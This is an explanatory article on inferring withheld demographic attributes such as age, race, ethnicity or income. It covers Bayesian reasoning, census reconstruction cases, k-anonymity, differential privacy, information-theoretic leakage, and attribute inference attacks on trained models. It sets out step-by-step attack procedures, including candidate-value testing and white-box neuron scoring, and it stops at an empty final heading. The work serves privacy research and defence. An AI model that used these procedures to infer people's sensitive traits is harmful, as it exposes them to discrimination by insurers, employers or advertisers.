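# Inferring sensitive demographic attributes from partial profiles: how machine learning does it, the privacy harms, and the defences

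## What it means to infer a hidden attribute

Attribute inference means guessing something a person has not disclosed, such as their age, gender, income or religion, from other facts about them. Online advertisers rely on it every day. Google's *About demographic targeting*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of an invented woman called Sarah, whose hobby is gardening. Sarah browses without signing in, so the gender field for her browser is blank. Many of the gardening sites she visits have mostly female readers, so Google could put her browser in its "female" category and show her ads from companies that want to reach women. The guess is right in Sarah's case, but a man who read the same sites could easily get the same label.

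Google similarly estimates users' age (in six brackets, from 18–24 to 65+), whether they are parents and, in some countries, their household income. It labels people it cannot place "Unknown", and warns advertisers that leaving this group out may exclude a substantial part of their audience. In a report under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, said that as of January 2024 LinkedIn may infer a member's likely age and gender from their profile. The report distinguishes between data that members provide, data that LinkedIn observes as they use the site, and data that it infers from both.

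Sarah's browsing history is a *partial profile*, meaning the known facts about a person when at least one other fact is missing or withheld. Her gender is the *sensitive attribute*, which here means a characteristic that a person has withheld and someone else wants to guess. Many people would not mind a stranger knowing their gender, but the same method works on religion or sexual orientation. The gardening sites are a *proxy*, a harmless-looking feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute.

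The *base rate*, or prior, is how common an attribute value is in a population, before anything else is known about the individual. Sometimes the base rate is enough to guess the value. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, quotes a US Census Bureau example: 89.4% of Montana's respondents in 2010 gave their race as "White Alone", so someone who knows only that a respondent lived in Montana can guess their answer with high confidence.

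Whoever infers the hidden attribute is called the *adversary*, a term from computer security that implies no malice. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) lists the social network itself, advertisers and data brokers as possible adversaries. A government can also be one, as can a researcher who only wants to measure the risk.

A *privacy constraint* is a rule or technical limit on what someone may collect, release or infer. In its iPhone apps, Google uses people's activity on other companies' sites to estimate their demographics only if they have consented to tracking. American census law, Title 13, forbids any publication that would let a reader identify a respondent's data. According to its FAQ page *Disclosure Avoidance*, the U.S. Census Bureau has complied by suppressing table cells, swapping records between similar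 households and, most recently, adding random noise under a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Constraints on inference itself are harder to write, because the inputs are often innocuous, such as an interest in gardening.

### Turning clues into a probability

The arithmetic behind these guesses is Bayes' rule. It starts from the base rate, written as odds, and multiplies by the strength of each clue:

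odds after the clue = odds before × (how common the clue is among people with the attribute ÷ how common it is among everyone else)

Suppose a website has 1,000 users, of whom 20% are over 65. The odds that a random user is over 65 are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Suppose also that 30% of the older users follow a page about pensions, but only 5% of the younger ones do. Following the page is six times as common among the older users, so the odds that a follower is over 65 are six times higher, at 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. Counting the followers gives the same answer, since 60 older users and 40 younger ones follow the page.

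A second clue might be logging in before six in the morning, which 40% of older users do and 20% of younger ones. Because the habit is twice as common among older users, the odds double to 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, and the probability that the user is over 65 rises to 75%. Each clue is weak evidence by itself, but together they move a user who never disclosed their age from "probably not over 65" to "probably over 65".

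The second multiplication was valid only if, within each age group, following the pensions page makes a person no more and no less likely to log in early. Real clues tend to overlap. Suppose the second clue had instead been a subscription to the page's newsletter, which every follower gets automatically. The subscription would add no information about a follower, so the correct probability would stay at 60%, but an adversary who multiplied anyway would report 75%. Treating five such redundant clues as if each doubled the odds would raise them from 1.5:1 to 48:1, giving 98% confidence when the evidence supports only 60%.

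Such overlap is normal, and *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (2026) points out that populations with no dependency between attributes are rare. Researchers have still found it convenient to assume that attributes are independent. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) criticise two well-known earlier attacks for making this assumption.

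In practice, a classifier, meaning a program that learns to sort cases into categories, estimates weights such as "six times as common" from examples. In the attack Jia and Gong describe, the adversary collects data on users who disclose both their ordinary activity and the attribute in question, trains a classifier to predict the attribute from the activity, and then runs it on users who did not disclose the attribute. Users who disclose the attribute thus provide the labelled examples the method needs to infer it for others. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) spells out that attackers who hold only a protected version of the data also need such examples.

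Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, does almost the same calculation as above, but adds logarithms where Bayes' rule multiplies odds. The base rate contributes −1.39, the pensions page +1.79 and the early login +0.69. The total is 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1. The advantage over multiplying by hand is that logistic regression fits all the weights together, so two clues that carry the same information split the weight between them. Neural networks can also learn that a clue's meaning depends on which other clues are present.

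Better fitting can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. People who state their age may differ from people who hide it. If 70-year-olds who leave the field blank behave more like 40-year-olds than those who fill it in do, the learned weights will be wrong for the very people whose age the adversary wants to infer.

### What anyone could guess, and what the records give away

Studies of attribute inference address two questions, and confusing them has caused a good deal of argument. The first is what anyone could guess about a person from patterns in the population. The second is what a trained model or a published set of statistics reveals about the people whose records were used to produce it.

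The guess about Sarah is an inference from population patterns. If Google had left Sarah's data out when working out which sites attract women, its guess about her would be the same. Statisticians call this *imputation* when they use it to fill gaps in survey data. Jayaraman and Evans note that survey researchers have studied it since the 1970s but have not traditionally regarded it as a privacy issue.

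Published statistics can leak a sensitive attribute from a person's own record. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), a study largely by Census Bureau staff, gives a clear example from a block in Jefferson County, Alabama. In 2010 the block had 16 residents, 12 Black and four White. An adversary who knows only the block should guess "Black" for everyone, and will be right 12 times. But the published tables show exactly one man aged 67 to 69 on the block, and they show that he is White and not Hispanic. Anyone who knows his address, sex and age can therefore look up his race. If his record were removed from the census, the tables would show no man of that age, and the adversary would wrongly guess that he was Black.

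Comparing what an adversary can infer with and without a person's record in the data distinguishes a leak from a guess. The Bureau had swapped some households before it made the tables, so the adversary is certain about the census file but only nearly certain about the man. This example uses only tables, but a trained model can leak in the same way if it has retained details of particular training records.

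The Alabama case is also easy for the adversary. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) sets out two conditions for inferring a confidential value with certainty. The data must cover the whole population, since otherwise another man of the same age might live on the block but be missing from the file. Everyone in the data who matches the known facts must also share the same value. A census is designed to count everyone, so it nearly meets the first condition, and the second holds automatically when only one man in his late sixties lives on the block. Domingo-Ferrer argues that most training sets are only samples and contain more variety, which lets the target plausibly deny the inference. This is a good argument against certainty, but it is weaker against an adversary who is content with 90% confidence, as an advertiser would be.

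Researchers disagree about whether guessing from population patterns violates privacy at all. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that it does not. Their example is a smoker, Mr S. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised, even if the studies finished before he was born. They argue that calling this a breach of his privacy would make science a privacy attack. In their view, predicting someone's ethnicity from surname and address is similar, because the prediction concerns a statistical relationship and changes if the person moves house. Jayaraman and Evans agree with a view they credit to the computer scientist Graham Cormode, that a model which allows a more accurate guess about an individual creates a privacy risk whether or not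 the individual was in the training data.

Much of this disagreement is about who is responsible. Bun and colleagues were defending the Census Bureau's methods, and it seems right that an organisation that holds records can promise only that taking part will not expose you. That promise is of limited comfort to someone who left the field blank, because an employer who works out an applicant's religion knows it no matter how they did it. The remedy does depend on how they did it. Keeping your record out of a training set stops it from leaking, but does nothing about a pattern that millions of other people's records have already established.

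### Scores and baselines

Measuring an adversary's success takes some care. Another invented population has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are over 65. One adversary simply labels everyone "under 65". A second trains a classifier that flags 120 people as over 65, 60 of them correctly.

| Score | Always "under 65" | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision, over 65 | no one flagged | 50% |
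| Recall, over 65 | 0% | 60% |
| F1, over 65 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all guesses that are right. The two adversaries have the same accuracy, although the lazy one has not found a single older person. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who really have the attribute. *Recall* is the share of people with the attribute whom the adversary flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1 and stays low if either one is low. *Weighted F1* is the average of each group's F1, weighted by group size. Since the under-65s make up nine tenths of that average, the lazy adversary still scores 0.85, which could be mistaken for a good result.

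Many classifiers give each person a score and let the user choose the cut-off for a positive label. *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, summarises performance over every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does giving everyone the same label, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC takes no account of the base rate, so it can overstate how well a classifier identifies people with a rare attribute. A yes-or-no test that flags 90% of people with an attribute and 10% of everyone else has an AUC of 0.9. If one person in a hundred has the attribute, only about one in twelve of those flagged will have it.

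*Attack success rate*, the loosest of these measures, is the share of guesses that are correct under a study's own rules. In one study, only the exact age may count, while in another the right decade may be enough or the attacker may get three tries. A 70% success rate could be strong or weak, depending on the rules and the number of possible answers.

Every score needs a baseline, meaning the result that a simpler method would get on the same people. The simplest is the majority guess, which names the most common value every time. In the experiments of Jayaraman and Evans, it outperformed three of the four attacks on trained models in three of four settings. Claims about leaks from training records need a stronger baseline, because imputation could succeed without the model. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones), trains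 the same guessing method twice, once on the synthetic records and once on separate data from the same population. Only an improvement over the separate data counts as a leak. Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, find that some prominent attack papers lack a correct baseline of this kind and therefore overstate the risk.

A baseline can also mislead, as the census shows. An early version of the Bureau's simulated attack inferred race and ethnicity with 75% precision for 85% of respondents, given their address, age and sex. Francis replied that guessing the majority for each block achieves the same 75% precision for 98% of people, given the address alone, and concluded that the Bureau was measuring privacy badly. He has a point about the averages, but *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*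 (2023) objects that his method is always wrong about anyone who differs from the majority on their block. These are the people the tables could harm, like the White man in Alabama. Abowd and colleagues counted 3.4 million people who differed from their block's majority, were the only person of their sex and age band there, and lived on blocks that the tables exposed completely. The Bureau's attack was right 95% of the time for these people.

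## What mathematics says privacy protection can and cannot promise

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius set a goal for published statistics that nobody should learn anything about an individual from them that they could not have learned without access. The smoker Mr S shows how hard this is, because a study of strangers changes what people can conclude about him. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet the goal in general, because an adversary may hold outside knowledge that becomes revealing only when combined with the release.

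In their example, people regard exact height as sensitive, and an agency publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but with the published average the adversary can work out her exact height. Leaving her record out of the data would not have protected her. Dwork had already pointed out in an earlier paper, *Differential Privacy*, that people outside the database are also at risk.

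Hardly anyone would know such an odd fact, but the proof only has to show that one exists for every useful release. In an invented example, the secret is whether Anna earns more than $50,000, and the release will reveal whether most households in her town rent their homes. Before publication, both answers about renting are equally likely, whatever Anna earns. Someone who has seen all the data gives the adversary a note that says "same" if the two questions have the same answer and "different" if they do not. On its own, the note reveals nothing about Anna's income, because "same" is equally likely whether or not she earns more than $50,000. After publication, the adversary can combine the note with the answer about renting to work out whether she does. The proof borrows this method from cryptography. The note is a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key that the sender uses once),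 and the published statistic is the key.

The full proof covers longer secrets and messier statistics. It assumes that the published answers are unpredictable enough to supply a key as long as the secret, and that the release alone does not expose the secret. Adding noise does not help if the noisy answers stay close to the true ones, because an error-correcting version of the method recovers the same key from either. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and they do not want agencies to give up on limiting disclosure. But they attribute the problem to usefulness itself, because the legitimate reader of published statistics may also be the adversary, whereas the sender of an encrypted message can give the key to the recipient and keep it from the eavesdropper.

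### Hiding people in groups

A less ambitious protection is to blur the records before publishing them, for example by replacing exact ages with age bands. A table is *k-anonymous* if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. The White man in Jefferson County was the only man of his age band on his block, so a publisher applying this rule would have had to blur his details until they matched other people's.

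Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of ways to minimise data, that k-anonymity limits the chance of picking out the right record to 1/k, but the sensitive value can still leak if all k records share it. Suppose a published survey contains five men in their sixties from one district, and all five have incomes under $20,000. Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that description took part learns his income band without knowing which record is his.

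*L-diversity* closes this gap by requiring variety in each group's sensitive values. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) uses a simplified version in which no value may make up more than 1/l of a group. With l set to 5, the five men would need five different income bands, and a reader who looked only at their group would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the neighbour's. A stricter rule, *t-closeness*, requires each group's mix of values to resemble that of the whole table.

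However, a reader can compare groups. Cormode describes how the deFinetti attack, devised by the computer scientist Daniel Kifer, exploits this. If groups with more graduates also tend to contain more high incomes, then graduates probably earn more, even though the publisher never links a particular graduate to a particular income. The attack first matches people to values at random within each group. It then finds the patterns those matches imply, reshuffles the matches to fit the patterns better, and repeats. Cormode ran it for a thousand rounds on a data set with 14 occupations. With groups of seven, where l-diversity is supposed to limit the adversary's accuracy to about 14%, the attack was clearly more accurate than that, but still below 30%. Merging the groups into larger ones reduced its accuracy further.

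### Differential privacy

Dalenius compared what people can learn with a release and without it. *Differential privacy*, which Dwork and Frank McSherry defined in 2006, instead compares a release that uses your record with one that does not. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

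Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The two data sets are interchangeable in the definition, so the limit applies whether a person's record is added or removed. Epsilon (ε) caps how much any one record can change the probability of anything the procedure might publish. If ε is 0, the data have no effect on the output, so the release is perfectly private but useless. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

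The same cap applies to any consequence of the output. Dwork and Naor give the example of an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. If the insurer would have refused her with a probability of 20% without her data in the database, then at ε = 0.1 including her data can raise this to 22.1% at most. The guarantee is weaker for a group whose data are all included. For a household of five, the probability can rise by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65.

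To publish counts under this guarantee, an agency typically adds random noise whose size is the number of counts one person can affect, divided by ε. In an invented county, 30% of adults earn more than $60,000. A stranger knows that Ruth, who lives there, is a dental hygienist, but has no idea what hygienists earn, and so puts her chance of earning over $60,000 at 30%. The agency then publishes the number of residents above and below that income in each occupation, with ε set to 0.1. Each resident affects one count, so the noise is typically around 10. In the county, 1,600 hygienists earn over $60,000 and 400 do not, and the published figures happen to be 1,609 and 393. The stranger now puts Ruth's chance of earning over $60,000 at 80%.

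If Ruth had refused to take part, the true counts would have been 1,599 and 400, and the stranger would have reached the same conclusion. The odds that she earns over $60,000 have risen more than ninefold, from 3:7 to 4:1. The guarantee has worked as designed, and epsilon doesn't limit this change because it comes from data about the other 1,999 hygienists.

### Whether a good guess is a violation

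Cormode showed that this happens with real data. He used a census-style survey of about 30,700 adults and a 1997 survey of about 10,100 internet users, and took from each only counts with differentially private noise added. From these counts he built a naive Bayes classifier, which combines clues as if they were independent. Its accuracy fell only gradually as he added noise, and was still better than trivial at ε = 0.01, which is stricter than the 0.1 to 1 that researchers had generally used. The classifier was more than 80% confident of the marital status of about a quarter of the adults, but was that confident of the incomes of only 3% of the internet users. In some tests, 85% of such confident guesses were right.

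He also tested the classifier on people whose records he had held back, and it was about as accurate. These people had contributed no data, so the accuracy must have come from population patterns. This matters for his comparison with l-diversity, where differentially private data sometimes allowed *more* accurate guesses than l-diverse data with large groups. The scores measure somewhat different things, because part of the adversary's success against l-diverse data can come from finding the target's own group and ruling out every value that is not in it, which is a leak from the target's record. Differential privacy restricts leaks of that kind but does not restrict inference from population patterns.

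Cormode accepts that none of this breaks the promise of differential privacy, but he calls it an attack because it is a disclosure in Dalenius's sense. His adversary needs only the reasonable assumption that the target resembles other people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, whereas the adversary in the height example needed an obscure fact about Lithuanian women. Most adversaries could not have found the pattern themselves. No one would run a multi-million-dollar genetic study to learn about a neighbour, but they might use its published results, which are free. Cormode adds that a wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one, for example if an insurer acts on it.

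Supporters of differential privacy reply, as in the case of Mr S, that his definition of disclosure would condemn nearly all useful research. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to any test that compares beliefs before and after a release. The 2021 post *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, whose signers include Dwork and Naor, responded to a working paper in which Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Predictions based on differentially private census data seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 census, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. The signers answered that the result showed the system was working, because it had preserved a statistical relationship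 while protecting the individual records.

Slavković and Seeman (2023) describe privacy researchers as increasingly polarised over the US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy. But Francis, one of the Bureau's critics, agrees with its defenders about guessing someone's race from the majority on their block. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, he calls this a "non-attack" because he thinks the Bureau intends people to be able to make such inferences.

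Cormode's definition makes a poor rule for a statistical agency because Dwork and Naor's proof shows that no useful release could reliably satisfy it. But he is right that a release can harm people even when it fully protects them as differential privacy defines protection. If a study finds that some easily observed trait predicts a stigmatised illness, someone has to decide whether to publish the finding by weighing its value against what insurers or employers might do with it, even if ε is set to 0.1.

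### Measuring leakage in bits

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) uses information theory to model a user who has a private attribute, S, and is willing to share other data, X, in return for a service. Because X is correlated with S, the user sends a distorted version, Y, instead.

To measure what Y gives away, information theorists count uncertainty in bits. If the probability of "yes" is p, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no attribute is

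H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty about a sensitive attribute S with two possible values is 1 bit when the values are equally likely, 0.72 bits when the split is 80 to 20, and zero when the value is certain. *Mutual information*, written I(S;Y), is the average number of bits by which seeing the data Y reduces that uncertainty. If S is evenly split and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain on average after the adversary sees Y, then Y has leaked 0.28 bits.

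Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty about an attribute into a minimum error rate for anyone guessing it. If an adversary guesses a yes-or-no attribute wrongly a fraction e of the time, the remaining uncertainty can be no greater than that of a coin that lands heads a fraction e of the time. So if 0.72 bits remain, every adversary will be wrong at least 20% of the time, regardless of computing power or method.

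This is an average, and it can hide large differences between users. Suppose Y reveals the attribute completely for 28% of users and reveals nothing about the rest. The remaining uncertainty is again 0.72 bits, and the adversary's overall error rate is 36%, well above Fano's minimum, yet more than a quarter of users have no protection. The initial uncertainty also depends on the base rate. If only one person in ten has the attribute, it is just 0.47 bits.

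Makhdoumi and colleagues defend mutual information as a general-purpose measure by proving that it limits what any adversary can gain, as long as the cost of a bad guess is bounded. If L is the largest possible cost, then Y lowers the adversary's expected cost by at most

2√2 × L × √I(S;Y)

with the information in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. The limit is loose. If the largest cost is 1, a tiny leak of 0.01 units guarantees only that the expected cost falls by no more than 0.28.

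The *privacy funnel* is their name for the problem of choosing the best distortion:

minimise I(S;Y), subject to I(X;Y) ≥ R

In words, the user must pass on at least R bits about the data they are willing to share, while leaking as little as possible about S. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Makhdoumi and colleagues start by releasing X unchanged and then repeatedly merge two of its values, such as two age brackets. Each time, they choose the pair that most reduces the leakage while keeping at least R bits of useful information.

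They tested this method on a sample of the US population from 1994. The private attributes were age and whether income was above $50,000, and the data for release were age, gender and education. They also ran the method in reverse, looking for merges that leaked as much as possible for the same amount of useful information. The gap between the two results shows that a careless choice of merges can leak much more about the private attributes, even when the release is equally informative about the original data. The method requires the designer to know how the private and shared data are related in the population, and it protects only the attributes the designer has listed.

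A release can sometimes avoid leaking anything about a listed attribute. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) defines *perfect privacy* as a release that carries some information about the profile and none about the sensitive attribute. In a trivial example, a profile has two unrelated parts and only one is correlated with religion, so the user can safely share the other. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) studies how much task-relevant information can survive under this condition. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) uses a different measure of leakage and also found, in experiments, that a release with zero leakage could still have some use.

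### Revealing the answer and nothing else

Some machine-learning researchers have hoped for a more general protection, called *least-privilege learning*. A user's phone would convert a photo into a *representation*, a list of numbers computed by a neural network, and send only this to an online service. Ideally, the service could use the representation only for its intended task, such as verifying the user's identity. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the first formal definition of this idea and proved that it conflicts with usefulness.

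They begin by conceding that the task's answer may itself be revealing. In a set of about 13,000 face photos, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so a service that learns the first gets a slightly better guess at the second. Stadler and colleagues call this *fundamental leakage*, and do not count it against the representation. What they count is the improvement beyond it. If Y is the task's label, Z the representation and S some other attribute, the leakage is

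log₂ (chance of guessing S correctly from Z and Y ÷ chance of guessing S correctly from Y alone)

They measure usefulness in a similar way, as the improvement in guessing Y from Z over always guessing the most common label. They prove that if a representation's usefulness exceeds some level γ, its leakage about at least one attribute must also exceed γ. The result also holds when mutual information is the measure of usefulness, and it applies to every way of computing the representation.

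The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and, more importantly, that every label is possible for every input. The second assumption is realistic when labels are subjective or unreliable, as with judgements about whether someone is smiling. It fails when the input completely determines the label. In that case the phone can work out the label and send only that, which by definition leaks nothing beyond the label.

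The attribute that leaks may be of no interest to anyone, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. In an example with four equally common photos, A to D, viewers describe A and B as smiling nine times out of ten, and C and D one time out of ten. A phone sends the service only which pair the photo belongs to, A and B or C and D. This raises the service's accuracy in predicting the viewers' label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

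Each case labelled "smiling" now gets a number from 1 to 20. Photo A gets a random number from 1 to 9, B gets one from 10 to 18, C gets 19 and D gets 20. Each number is equally likely, so an adversary with only the label guesses it correctly 5% of the time. With the phone's message as well, the adversary knows when the number must be 19 or 20, and the success rate doubles to 10%. (Cases labelled "not smiling" work the same way with the pairs reversed.) The adversary gains at least as much as the service, as the theorem requires, but the number has no meaning and the adversary is still wrong 90% of the time. Although the phone sends only its best guess at the answer, even this counts as a leak under the theorem, because the guess contains information about the photo that the viewers' unreliable label does not.

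Stadler and colleagues therefore needed experiments to show that networks also leak attributes people care about. They trained networks on the face photos for 12 different tasks, and gave the adversary a separate, labelled fifth of the photos to learn from. For every task, the adversary's gain on at least one of the other attributes was larger than the network's usefulness for the task. Representations trained to detect smiles, for instance, improved guesses about whether the person was White. When they trained a network to hide the attribute that leaked most, it still leaked another.

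They also proved that local differential privacy, in which each user's device randomises data before sending it, satisfies their least-privilege condition with γ equal to its ε. Some researchers had proposed least-privilege learning as a way to get similar protection with less loss of usefulness. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, the same limit on usefulness applies to both.

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the theorem, though Stadler and colleagues suggest two ways around it: looking for tasks in which some labels are impossible for some inputs, or counting only attributes that an adversary could feasibly identify, which would exclude oddities like the numbers from 1 to 20. This restriction would abandon the original promise to reveal "nothing else", but it is closer to what most users want. The privacy funnel makes a similar compromise by protecting only listed attributes,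 so it can sometimes reduce leakage to zero without contradicting the theorem. Evidence that supposedly minimal representations leak has continued to appear. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* reports that representations shared by several related tasks can leak sensitive information about the tasks used to train them, even to an adversary who can only submit inputs and observe the resulting numbers.

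## Experiments that attack trained models to recover a missing attribute

Since 2014, computer scientists have attacked trained models to test whether the models reveal facts about the people in their training data. The researchers usually train the model themselves, so they can check every guess and compare people in the training data with people outside it. This makes the experiments good at measuring what someone risks by having their record used in training. The experiments cannot measure how often such attacks happen in practice, and they assume an unusually well-informed adversary, who typically knows everything in the target's record except one attribute.

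### Trying every possible value

Fredrikson and colleagues began this line of work by using a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to infer patients' genetic markers. Most later attacks follow the same approach.

Suppose a model predicts from age, job, marital status and other facts whether someone earns over $90,000. Carla, an invented engineer, is in its training data. The adversary knows that she earns over $90,000 and knows the rest of her record, except whether she is married. The attack then goes as follows:

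1. Complete Carla's record twice, once with "married" and once with "single".
2. Submit both versions to the model, and note the label it predicts and its confidence.
3. Keep the value whose output best fits Carla's true label, "over $90,000".

The main attacks use different criteria for the best fit. In the rules below, t is a candidate value, y is the person's true label, and y(t) is the label the model predicts when the record contains t.

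Fredrikson and colleagues choose the t that maximises

Pr[t] × Pr[model predicts y(t) | true label is y]

The first factor is the base rate of the value. The second is how the model usually behaves, such as how often it predicts "over $90,000" for people who really earn that much.

Yeom and colleagues (2018) use *membership inference*, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. They choose the t that maximises

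Pr[t] × M(t)

where M(t) is 1 if a membership test accepts the completed record and 0 if it does not. Their test accepts a record when the model's confidence in the true label is above a threshold. If several values pass, the rule picks the most common.

In 2022 Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, dropped the base rate and relied on the model's output alone:

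- If y(t) = y for exactly one value, choose that value.
- If y(t) = y for several values, choose the one with the highest confidence.
- If y(t) = y for none of them, choose the one with the lowest confidence.

The attack is based on the idea that the model saw the real record during training, so it is more likely to be right, and confident, when the missing value is filled in correctly. By the same reasoning, if the model is wrong for every possible value, the best guess is the value that produces the least confident mistake.

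The rules can give different guesses for the same record. Suppose 45% of people are married and 55% are single. The model predicts "over $90,000" for both versions of Carla's record, with 80% confidence for "married" and 55% for "single". Fredrikson's second factor is the same for both, so the base rate decides and the guess is "single". Yeom's rule gives "married" if the threshold is 75% and "single" if it is 50%, because both versions then pass. Mehnaz's rule gives "married".

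Mehnaz and colleagues also devised an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and found it about as effective. Hiding a model's confidence scores therefore gives little protection.

### The comparison with imputation

A correct guess about Carla could come from imputation rather than a leak from her record. Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with guesses made without the model, such as always naming the most common value, and reported that the attacks did much better. But those guesses also used nothing the adversary knew about the target.

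Jayaraman and Evans supplied the missing comparison later in 2022. Their imputation rule chooses the t that maximises

Pr[t | the person's known attributes]

They estimated this probability with a neural network trained on other people's records.

The test used two data sets. One contained 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The other contained about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US Census Bureau survey, and the model predicted whether a person earned over $90,000. Each model was trained on 50,000 records. The table shows how often each method guessed the missing attribute correctly.

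| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz attack | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Confidence in true label | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence × imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The last two rows are simplified versions of the Yeom attack that Jayaraman and Evans wrote. The attacks did worst on race, which had seven possible values in the census data. The Mehnaz attack was right 6% of the time, compared with 14% for picking a race at random. It probably failed because it ignores base rates and so predicts rare values far too often.

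Only the attack that included imputation was more accurate than always guessing the most common value in every column, and it was one to five percentage points more accurate than imputation alone. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that these attacks succeeded mainly because of imputation. That conclusion fits three of the columns, but for gender in the census data, two attacks that used no imputation were four points more accurate than imputation alone. The adversary therefore learned something extra from the model, though not necessarily about individual records.

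### Looking inside the model

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack identifies people with a rare attribute, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the adversary pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in the training data. Random choices would be right about 28% of the time, the share of those patients who were Hispanic.

They also gave the adversary *white-box access*, which allows inspection of a model's internal workings. The earlier attacks had needed only *black-box access*, the ability to submit queries and see the results. In the white-box attack, the adversary starts with some patients whose ethnicity is already known, sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in every record, and runs the records through the model. The adversary then looks for neurons that are more active for the patients who really are Hispanic. Because the ethnicity field is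 now the same for everyone, these neurons must be responding to other facts correlated with being Hispanic. The attack then scores each target by the activity of the ten neurons that best separate the two groups.

This table shows the share of the top 100 who really were Hispanic. The adversary's own sample of complete records shrinks from left to right, and both attacks also use imputation.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
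|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference, since the gap between 0.62 and 0.64 is within the margin of error. With 50 records, imputation did worse than chance, while the white-box attack was right half the time. Without imputation, the white-box attack scored 0.49 with 5,000 records and 0.47 with 50. The black-box attack by itself never did better than chance.

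Part of the gap at 50 records may be due to a poor baseline. For identifying Asian people in the census data, imputation scored 0.55 with 50 records but only 0.25 with 500, which suggests that the neural network was erratic with so little data. A simpler method might have scored higher. But the white-box attack scored 0.82 with 500 census records, and a gap that large is hard to attribute to the baseline alone.

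The adversary was still learning about the population. Jayaraman and Evans found an average of 39 Hispanic patients per run whom imputation had confidently missed but the white-box attack had identified. When they removed these patients' records and retrained the model, the attack still identified 23 of them. Refusing to let the hospital use their records would probably not have protected most of these patients.

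This is also why differential privacy did not help. Jayaraman and Evans retrained both models with ε set to 1, and the white-box attack remained about as precise. With 50 hospital records it scored 0.52, against 0.50 without the protection. As with the dental hygienist Ruth, the exposure came from a pattern in thousands of other people's records, which differential privacy leaves in place. After retraining, the white-box attack alone scored 0.49 on patients in the training data and 0.48 on patients outside it. Differential privacy limits the difference between those two figures, which was already negligible.

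The protection also lowered the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. The census model's accuracy stayed at 86%, but the average correlation between its ten chosen neurons and being Asian rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that noise that blurs individual records may make a group pattern stand out more.

### Why exact values are hard to recover

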